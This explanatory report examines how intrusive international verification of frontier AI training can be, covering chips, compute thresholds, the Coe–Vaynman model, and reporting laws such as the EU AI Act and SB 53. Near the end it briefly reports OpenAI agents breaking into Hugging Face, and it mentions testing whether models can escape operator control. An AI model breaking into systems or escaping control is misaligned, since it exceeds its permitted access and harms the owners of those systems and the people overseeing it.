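# International monitoring of AI: how intrusive it can be and still win agreement

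## What international monitoring of AI would check

International monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is the collection of information, by states or by a body acting for them, about who is developing advanced AI systems, where, and on what scale. It is still mostly a proposal. It is usually proposed as a way to support an agreement in which two or more governments promise to limit the systems they build, or at least to warn each other before building them. Each government would want reason to believe the others' promises. Checking them would require some access to places that hold commercial secrets and, increasingly, military ones, and the proposals disagree about how close the inspection should be.

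### Training runs, chips and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers in a training run, a long computation that adjusts them step by step to fit an enormous body of data. Shorter computations, called fine-tuning, then shape how the model behaves. Using the finished model to do work is called inference. Most of this happens on specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that the largest models of 2025 each required tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

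In AI, "compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they do. The calculation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can use the same method to calculate an upper limit on the training that could have happened there.

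A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement's duties apply. Proposals differ widely on what those duties should be. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China must declare any run above the threshold in advance and accept monitoring of it, but may still go ahead with it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold, under US law and without a treaty, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict the scale of training itself to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

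Data and algorithms would be hard to monitor because they are files, which people can copy without anyone noticing. Chips are physical objects, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting with them: the most capable AI systems need compute; large clusters are easy to detect; suppliers can withhold chips, whereas nobody can withhold a published algorithm; engineers can measure what chips do; and the supply depends on very few companies, with one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues add that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips.

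These are good reasons to think that governments can count chips, but weaker reasons to think they can know what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can train a new model, run an old one or do something unrelated to AI. A developer could also split one large run into many small jobs, each below the threshold. Harack and colleagues suggest random checks on small jobs. If checkers test one job in a hundred, the chance that they miss every piece of a run split into a thousand jobs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This makes the optimistic assumption that a test always recognises a piece of a larger run. Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. A threshold that covers every dangerous run one year may miss some a few years later unless the parties keep lowering it.

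### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a power meter at a data centre records a month of unusually heavy use. Taking the reading is monitoring. Deciding whether the reading matches what the owner declared is verification, the process by which parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. If it does not match, the other governments' response, from a protest to leaving the agreement, is enforcement.

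Writers often treat monitoring and verification as the same thing, and Harack and colleagues explicitly count reporting and monitoring as parts of verification. The distinction matters in negotiation, though, because a government might accept monitoring equipment but reject an outsider's right to judge the readings. Harack and colleagues keep enforcement separate for a reason drawn from game theory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat, cooperation lasts only when each can detect the other's cheating and expects punishment for its own, so even perfect monitoring would deter very little if nobody enforced the agreement.

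### Declared and undeclared activity

Establishing that a government has no undeclared data centres is much harder than checking the ones it has listed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), builds its whole scheme on this distinction. For declared activity, checkers must confirm that models and their outputs came from the computations the developer described, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as a certain result on a safety test. For undeclared activity, checkers must account for all use of the data centres they know about, then rule out hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could support a violation.

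Visits to a country's known facilities cannot prove that it has no others. Inspectors can limit how large a hidden facility could be by subtracting the chips they have accounted for from the chips that production and trade records show the country to own. The difference has to be very small. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 50,000 would fall within the range that Harack and colleagues give for one of the largest training runs of 2025. Inspectors might therefore miss the kind of training run the agreement was meant to cover. Smuggled or secretly produced chips would add to the 50,000.

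### What makes a check intrusive

Intrusiveness means both the access a check requires and what that access can reveal beyond compliance. It depends first on whether the check needs consent. States photograph one another's territory from orbit without asking. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for this kind of observation, a state's other sensors and its intelligence work. A sensor inside a server hall, however, needs the owner's cooperation.

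An inspector might be allowed to see the outside of a building, the number and wiring of the chips in it, or the code, the data and the model itself. Harack and colleagues think an inspector who walks through a data centre would learn little beyond the layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the visit is meant to check. That seems right for a commercial site, but at a military one the location and number of the chips may themselves be secret. They concede that armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are.

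The frequency of inspections and the notice given also affect how much monitoring reveals. A sensor that runs all year reveals more than an annual visit. Inspections at a few hours' notice leave less time to hide violations, but they also leave an honest host less time to cover things the inspector doesn't need to see.

How much a government concedes by allowing inspections also depends on who the inspectors are. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms at home, though the rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a laboratory. Amodei has proposed giving an outsider that role, with the access of an employee. A government could accept either arrangement without letting a rival in. Giving a rival's inspectors the same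 access would be a far bigger concession, because evidence that reassures a rival can also help it.

### Whose agreement it takes

Whether a check would be accepted depends on which states have to agree to it. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so a deal between those two would cover most frontier AI development, and two governments can negotiate in more detail than nearly two hundred. *Proving the Negative* uses such a deal as its example but warns that a real one would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers facing checks at home could rent computing power abroad. Complete records of chip production would also require help from Taiwan, and probably from the Netherlands.

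A global treaty would leave fewer of these gaps, but many more governments could reject or weaken it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

### The range of options

Most proposals combine some of the following checks.

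| Option | How it works | What it shows | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Developers or states describe their own activities | What the reporter chooses to disclose | Little beyond the report |
| Outside observation | Satellites, power and trade data, intelligence | Location and rough scale of data centres | Whatever the observer can find without permission |
| Inspection of declared sites | Visits to listed facilities, sensors inside them | Whether buildings and chips match the declaration | Layout, chip numbers, some security arrangements |
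| Access to undeclared sites and people | Short-notice visits on suspicion, staff interviews, whistleblower channels | Signs of hidden sites, chips or training runs | Possibly secrets unrelated to AI |
| Confidential verification | Special hardware and cryptography test a claim about a computation | Whether the computation followed a rule | By design only the result; in practice also anything a flaw lets out |

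The rows are not ordered from mild to severe. Confidential verification should reveal less than any other method that examines the computation itself, but it places a heavy burden on the host, because somebody has to install or vet equipment in the host's own data centres.

Some national and state laws already provide for self-reporting. Under California's SB 53, the subject of Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), frontier developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. But no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo (November 2026), so the US government may lack the information it would need to pass to China.

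The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, but it describes a fairly cheap way to make self-reporting more reliable. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run. Cloud companies would confirm the notice before releasing the computing power, which would make the report a formal declaration that somebody else can check.

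Satellite images can reveal a large data centre that a government has not declared, but not what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore give them a supporting role in any agreement that regulates how developers build or use AI.

Inspectors can examine AI chips up close, but there are millions of them, too many to check by hand at short intervals. Harack and colleagues would limit physical visits to an initial check of each site, repeat checks after maintenance or when there is suspicion, and random samples.

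AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need no futuristic technology to monitor a slowdown, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Baker and colleagues say interviews and whistleblower programmes are among the quickest measures to set up, but that the effectiveness of both is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheating government needs and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie.

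The technical methods are further off. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both chip-based checks and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states that run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little is known. In late November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available mechanisms as unevenly developed and in need of more testing.

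### The origin of the "IAEA for AI"

The best-known model for an AI inspection body comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). In it, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities to check that material stays in peaceful use. Its AI counterpart would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, with the authority to "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it. Models well below the threshold would be exempt.

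Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported. He announced only an advisory body to prepare possible initiatives. By March 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many observers expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. The comparison still recurs. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) invoked the IAEA in July 2026 while complaining that no multilateral body had technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work, or any arrangement for evaluating training runs.

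No binding international regime for inspecting AI exists in December 2026. The nearest steps are both between the United States and China. One is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported was not yet operational in mid-November. The other is an understanding between the two countries' presidents on human control of military AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

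## Why access that reassures one state can endanger another

Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may leave knowing how best to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive, and rival states would often both be better off if they agreed to arm less, yet they seldom do. The two political scientists explain why with a mathematical model, which they test against Iraq's weapons programmes, the Cold War and the arms talks between the world wars. They do not discuss AI, but writers on AI verification have borrowed their idea of a transparency-security tradeoff, and the model can be used to ask how much intrusion an agreement needs and how much it can survive.

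### The arming state and the monitoring state

In the model, one state (the arming state) could build up its arms, and another (the monitoring state) wants to prevent that. The two are in a dispute, for example over territory. In each period the monitoring state either proposes a way to split whatever is in dispute or takes some burdensome action, such as an invasion, sanctions or a matching arms build-up. If it makes a proposal, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept, and then whether to invest secretly in new arms. The investment may fail, but the state can try again in the next period. Once it succeeds everyone knows, because the newly armed state has good reason to show its strength and demand a better split.

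Without an agreement, the arming state invests in weapons and keeps monitors out. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that its arming is no secret, since the other side already expects it. The state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A government's refusal to admit foreigners to its data centres is therefore poor evidence that it is cheating.

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm, and the monitoring state gives it a better share of the disputed prize in return. In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted communications. In an open deal, the arming state helps by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over records.

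### How much detection a deal needs

Consider an arming state that is thinking of cheating for one period. It compares what it might gain from the new arms with the reward it might lose. It loses the reward if the arms programme succeeds, because that ends the deal, and also if the programme fails and the other side notices. A closed deal is possible when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

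δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean the following:

- δ (delta) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret investment succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the value that the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of falling back into an arms race or war. It is also the most that the monitoring state can afford to offer as a reward.
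- k is the cost of one period of secret investment.
- G is the gain from successful cheating, measured against what the arming state would get if the other side caught and punished it.

This example uses δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.2 and S = 2. These numbers, like all the others used with the model below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. The disputed prize is worth 1 per period, or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over all future periods. A surplus of 2 means that falling out would destroy a fifth of that total.

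The left side of the inequality is then 0.36 + 1.44τ. If the gain from cheating is 6, the right side is 0.88, and the deal requires a detection chance of at least about 0.36 per period. If the gain is 8, the right side is 1.24, and the required chance rises to about 0.61. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with the gain from cheating and with how fast a state can arm.

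At the floor of 0.36, a state that kept cheating would succeed before the other side noticed about 41% of the time. The deal holds in theory because the risk of punishment is just enough to deter a state from starting to cheat, but a real government might want better odds.

Suppose satellites and spies give only a 0.2 chance of detection. Then neither closed deal is possible, and inspectors or other cooperation would have to make up the difference. If better satellites raised the chance to 0.4, the deal with a gain of 6 would need no inspectors.

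### Why a deal is always possible if nothing else leaks

Suppose that monitoring showed whether a state was arming and revealed nothing else. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state would lose nothing by giving access, so it could keep adding more until the chance of detection passed the minimum that a deal requires. In the example, the gain from cheating cannot exceed 10, the value of everything at stake, and even a gain that large would require a detection chance of only about 0.86.

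If monitoring gives perfect information, states may be able to agree to limit even a weapon that could overturn the balance of power. This is surprising, since such a weapon seems to be the hardest kind to limit. The proposed explanation is that the monitoring state learns about cheating immediately and can respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal therefore leaves it no weaker, and both sides save the cost of an arms race.

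The proof depends on periods being short, so that one side can do little arming before the other reacts. If λ doubles to 0.4 and the gain is still 6, the right side of the inequality becomes 1.96. The left side cannot exceed 1.8 even when detection is certain, so the deal fails. The equivalent danger for AI is monitoring that works too slowly. Mark Daley, who applies arms control theory to AI in War on the Rocks, observes that detecting a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning.

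### How much exposure a deal can survive

Monitoring usually reveals more than whether a state is complying. The monitoring state may learn enough to attack successfully or race more effectively, and then prefer that to keeping the deal. It can promise not to use what it learns, but nothing in the model makes the promise binding. The arming state can also abandon the deal by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

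The deal must give each state at least as much as that state could get by breaking it. If these two minimums add up to more than the total value at stake, no split can satisfy both states. Extra access improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, so the arming state can safely allow monitoring only up to a certain level, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

Assume first that the ceiling is a detection chance of 0.7. A deal is possible at either gain from cheating. When the gain is 6, any level of monitoring between 0.36 and 0.7 will do, but when it is 8 the negotiators have only the narrow range from 0.61 to 0.7. If the ceiling is 0.3, both deals fail, because any monitoring that would reassure one state would endanger the other. (This keeps S and G fixed for simplicity. In the full model exposure can change them as well, because the monitoring state may be able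 to attack a cheat whose weaknesses it has already seen.)

Bargaining over the number of visits cannot help if the most access one state can safely allow is less than the least the other needs for assurance. The parties would have to change what they limit, or find a way to get the same assurance with less exposure. Harack and colleagues say the tradeoff between assurance and security depends on how sensitive the revealed information is, how narrowly a check focuses on compliance, and what the other side's intelligence services already know. An inspection does not harm security if it reveals only what a rival already knows. A technical method that revealed only whether a state was complying would also avoid the tradeoff, if it worked as intended.

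Another possibility is for an outside body to inspect the arming state and tell its rival only whether that state is complying. This removes the problem in principle, but Coe and Vaynman warn that the rival may fear the body will conceal evidence of cheating, while the arming state may fear that the rival's spies will penetrate the body, as US spies reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to overcome both suspicions.

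*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology can make arms control harder when the same information also gives the monitoring state a military advantage. In an AI example from War on the Rocks, a series of summary reports on chip use, each harmless alone, might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. A state that worries about this will supply less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access.

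### Where AI data centres fit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe name two properties of a technology that affect these limits. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, to use an example from War on the Rocks. When the difference is hard to see, inspectors need to look more closely to have the same chance of catching a violation.

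The other property is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, the same amount of access will expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Long-range missiles in fixed silos are fairly easy to limit because they are recognisable and have few other uses. Nuclear material is harder to judge, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear plants are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Biotechnology is also hard to judge, and inspecting it can reveal more about those forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to do worst with technologies that have both problems, and they expect military AI to be one of them.

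Vaynman and Volpe's view may be too pessimistic for an agreement on large training runs. They were thinking of military AI systems whose purpose might be visible only in their code, whereas a large cluster of chips is easy to see. War on the Rocks places such a cluster somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

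To check that a declared run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. According to War on the Rocks, the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Harack and colleagues note that even knowing where chips are could help an attacker plan a cyberattack in peacetime.

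An agreement could avoid distinguishing military from civilian AI by limiting every training run above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian ones too. Their model leaves out bargains of this kind. With AI, states would give up whatever civilian benefits the largest models bring, and monitors would still need to tell a large training run from other heavy use of the same chips.

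*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends putting AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring exposes less. Separating them is presumably much cheaper before construction than afterwards, so governments have a reason to decide on this early, even if an agreement is years away.

### Commercial secrets

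A government may also turn inspectors away to protect its companies. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. Partly for this reason, the paper argues that any AI inspections should cover only the largest clusters. Disputes over export controls and defensive biological research also contributed to the protocol's failure, according to War on the Rocks. The convention still has no standing system of verification.

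Baker and colleagues judge that preventing serious security leaks has historically mattered more in verification than protecting trade secrets. The two are harder to separate with AI. A frontier company's most valuable possessions include its algorithms, data and model weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying the weights gives a visitor the model itself, whereas someone who learns how a missile factory works still has to build one.

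If governments believe that AI will determine military power, they will treat the loss of a leading AI system to a rival as a military loss, even if its developer is civilian. In the model, this lowers the limit on how much access they will accept. Companies also have practical influence over any agreement, because laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of the monitoring. A government that signed an agreement despite their objections would then depend on them for its records.

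### How well the assumptions fit

In the main version of the model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor, and the main results hold. But if the tradeoff is too severe for either state, there is no deal with mutual monitoring. If the states insist on equal access, the one with more to hide could therefore limit how much the other can see.

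The two-state model leaves out two effects that other countries could have. A state outside a US-Chinese agreement could continue building advanced AI, which would make restraint less valuable to the United States and China. Information collected by one party's inspectors could also reach several rivals.

The model also excludes false alarms, so the monitoring state never receives a signal of cheating if the arming state complies. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state may be punished even when it has complied.

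False alarms could be a serious problem in monitoring AI. Harack and colleagues report that it is very difficult to classify what chips are doing, even with plenty of data on their use and nobody trying to hide anything. If an honest state had a 5% chance of a false alarm each period, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one over ten periods. Agreeing to investigate an alarm before punishing anyone seems sensible, but investigators would need more access to the site that produced it.

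The assumption that arming is only a cost probably fits AI least well. A weapons programme uses up money, so two states that both give it up have the savings to share. A large training run, however, can produce a model that earns money or speeds up research. If one period of secret training brought in 0.5 instead of costing 0.2, then with a gain of 6 the detection floor would rise from 0.36 to about 0.85. The surplus would probably shrink too, because both sides would be giving up something useful, and if the surplus disappeared, no amount of monitoring could produce a deal.

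The War on the Rocks proposal assumes a shared interest in restraint and acknowledges that it hasn't established one. If a large lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front might not even want a system of mutual warnings. Coe and Vaynman's answer, in principle, is that the other side can offer a better settlement of their disputes in exchange for restraint. But it isn't obvious what Washington or Beijing could concede that would compensate the other for giving up a permanent lead it believed it could get.

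The states in the model also know how much there is to gain by cheating, but with AI they may disagree about this. A government that puts the gain at 8 will insist on a detection chance of 0.61, while one that puts it at 6 will think 0.36 is enough and may suspect that the demand for more is an excuse for spying.

### Proving that something does not exist

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can always raise the chance of detection by cooperating more. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors who can go anywhere at any time without notice are certain to detect cheating. This assumption is plausible for large, fixed installations such as nuclear reactors, but less so for chips that could sit in an ordinary building, because an inspector with permission to go anywhere still has to know where to go.

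A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a government can credibly account for what a known research team has been doing, but it would struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Publishing its laws and punishing domestic offenders would not prove its compliance either, since the government might be breaking the same rules in secret.

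This problem is separate from the transparency-security tradeoff, because it would remain even if the inspected state had no other secrets to protect. But it makes the tradeoff worse, because inspectors trying to rule out a hidden site have to look in many places that have nothing to do with AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how the difficulty of enforcement changes as a violation requires less computing power. They divide enforcement into controlling what monitored chips do, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records, and there are more buildings to check.

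Public information leaves large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covered buildings housing only about 15% of the total. The 4.5 million chips without a traced owner are not necessarily hidden, since about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole and smaller known companies hold some of the rest. But 1% of those 4.5 million would be 45,000 chips, enough for one of the largest training runs of 2025. Governments have intelligence services and could demand sales records, so they should do better than researchers using public sources, though nobody has shown how much better.

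Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A government might accept one thorough search more readily than a permanent right to search. The initial search would still be very intrusive, and it would come when the parties had the least experience of trusting each other.

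An honest state that a rival accuses of hiding a data centre can only respond by letting inspectors into more buildings. Each inspection that finds nothing makes a hidden site a little less likely, but may expose something unrelated to AI. At some point, reducing the remaining doubt no longer justifies the additional exposure, and technical evidence alone cannot settle where that point is. As War on the Rocks points out, governments have to decide how large a hidden training run they must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Opponents of an agreement can set that standard as high as they like, and treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

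## The case for starting with self-reporting and national checks

If opponents can always demand more proof than inspectors could supply, one response is to require less proof. Advocates of light monitoring would have developers report large training runs and safety practices to their own governments, which would check the reports and share some of the results. Foreign inspectors would not enter data centres. The work could begin without new chips or a treaty, and a country too small to staff an inspectorate could take part by passing a law. Officials would also have to define a training run, a serious incident and a dangerous capability, and any stricter agreement would need the same definitions.

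### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, offers a version of the argument that does not need a binding deal. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), he calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would therefore be made inside the two countries.

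The two governments could still warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can design a pathogen or escape its operator's control. Comparing tests carries some risk, because knowing how to test for a capability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If technical detail seemed too risky, officials could discuss testing in more general terms.

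By talking, each government would also learn something about the other. Without information, leaders in both countries are likely to assume that the other side is racing ahead with no precautions. An official who says that China takes a risk "very seriously" proves nothing, but Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has put real work into the problem. The Americans would gain confidence in Chinese officials' understanding, which is easier to get than confidence in their intentions. Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for looser controls on chip exports.

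Coe and Vaynman's minimum chance of detection does not apply here, because neither state is rewarding the other for keeping a promise. If the United States tests models for dangerous biological knowledge because it fears an attack at home, it has reason to keep testing even if China lies about its own tests.

The argument weakens as safety measures require greater sacrifices. A government might delay its leading model by six months only if its rival waited too, and talks between officials can't confirm that it is waiting. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that the parallel approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

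### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more formal system, called jurisdictional certification. States would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and a new International AI Organization would judge each country's regulator against these standards and certify the countries that passed. National regulators would license and supervise developers.

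This approach comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, which oversee the airlines. A similar AI auditor would look mostly at laws, budgets, staff and enforcement records, so model weights and training methods would stay with the company and its own government.

Trade restrictions would press countries to join. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme for reporting large training runs could work in a similar way. The board suggests that it could grow into a licensing system in which cloud companies rent large amounts of computing power only to certified developers from participating countries.

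These penalties would be credible against a small economy, but it is much harder to imagine the rest of the world refusing every American or Chinese product made with the help of AI. Certification also covers only civilian AI, and it tests whether a regulator is competent, so a regulator could pass and still keep quiet about a project its government wanted to hide.

### What a training-run report would contain

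A useful report would identify the developer and the site, and give the number and type of chips, the start date and expected length of the training run, and the total compute. It would also describe the planned safety tests and how the developer will protect the finished weights. Filing it before the run starts would give the government time to ask questions.

The developer can estimate the compute from the design of the model:

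training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations (FLOP). Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

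A regulator can compare this figure with one based on the hardware. About 33,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would take 90 days to do 10^26 operations. If the developer reported using 66,000 chips for the same period, the regulator would know to ask what the other half of the compute was used for. The answer may be innocent, such as failed runs or small experiments. But the comparison depends on an accurate chip count, which in a pure self-report also comes from the developer.

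The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model in the example produced 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, this would add 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 40%. A reporting rule has to specify whether this computation counts, or developers' figures will not be comparable.

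### The reporting rules that already exist

Several schemes collect parts of this information.

| Scheme | Who it covers | What developers report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to questions about risk management | 20 organisations in the first round, in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training compute, safety tests, serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
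| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, is the most international of these reporting schemes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs its reporting framework and publishes the answers. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The OECD's report *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analyses the first 20 submissions. The questions concern an organisation's general practices, so a government could read every answer without learning when or where the next large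 training run would take place.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a training-run report. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which goes beyond self-reporting. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Most leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

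The United States once had a national rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about plans to train models above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. It also required owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. China, by contrast, has a system of mandatory registration and testing that Sheehan describes as constantly evolving, and that was originally built to control information online.

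Companies tend to disclose little about their compute when disclosure is voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, gave major developers an average of about 40 points out of 100 for openness. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were among the least open about training data and training compute. This is evidence against relying on voluntary reports, but it is little evidence of how companies behave when a law requires an answer and a regulator can keep it confidential.

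### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A reporting law can work as written and still miss the most important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with far less. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report on comments by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

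McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He said reliance on that threshold had already left one incident outside regulation, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might cover more of its own models than of theirs.

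Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 about two years later. Each time the threshold was lowered, it would also cover more developers, including some whose models were well behind the frontier. Legislators can add other triggers, as New York has done with revenue, but a military laboratory or a young company may have no revenue.

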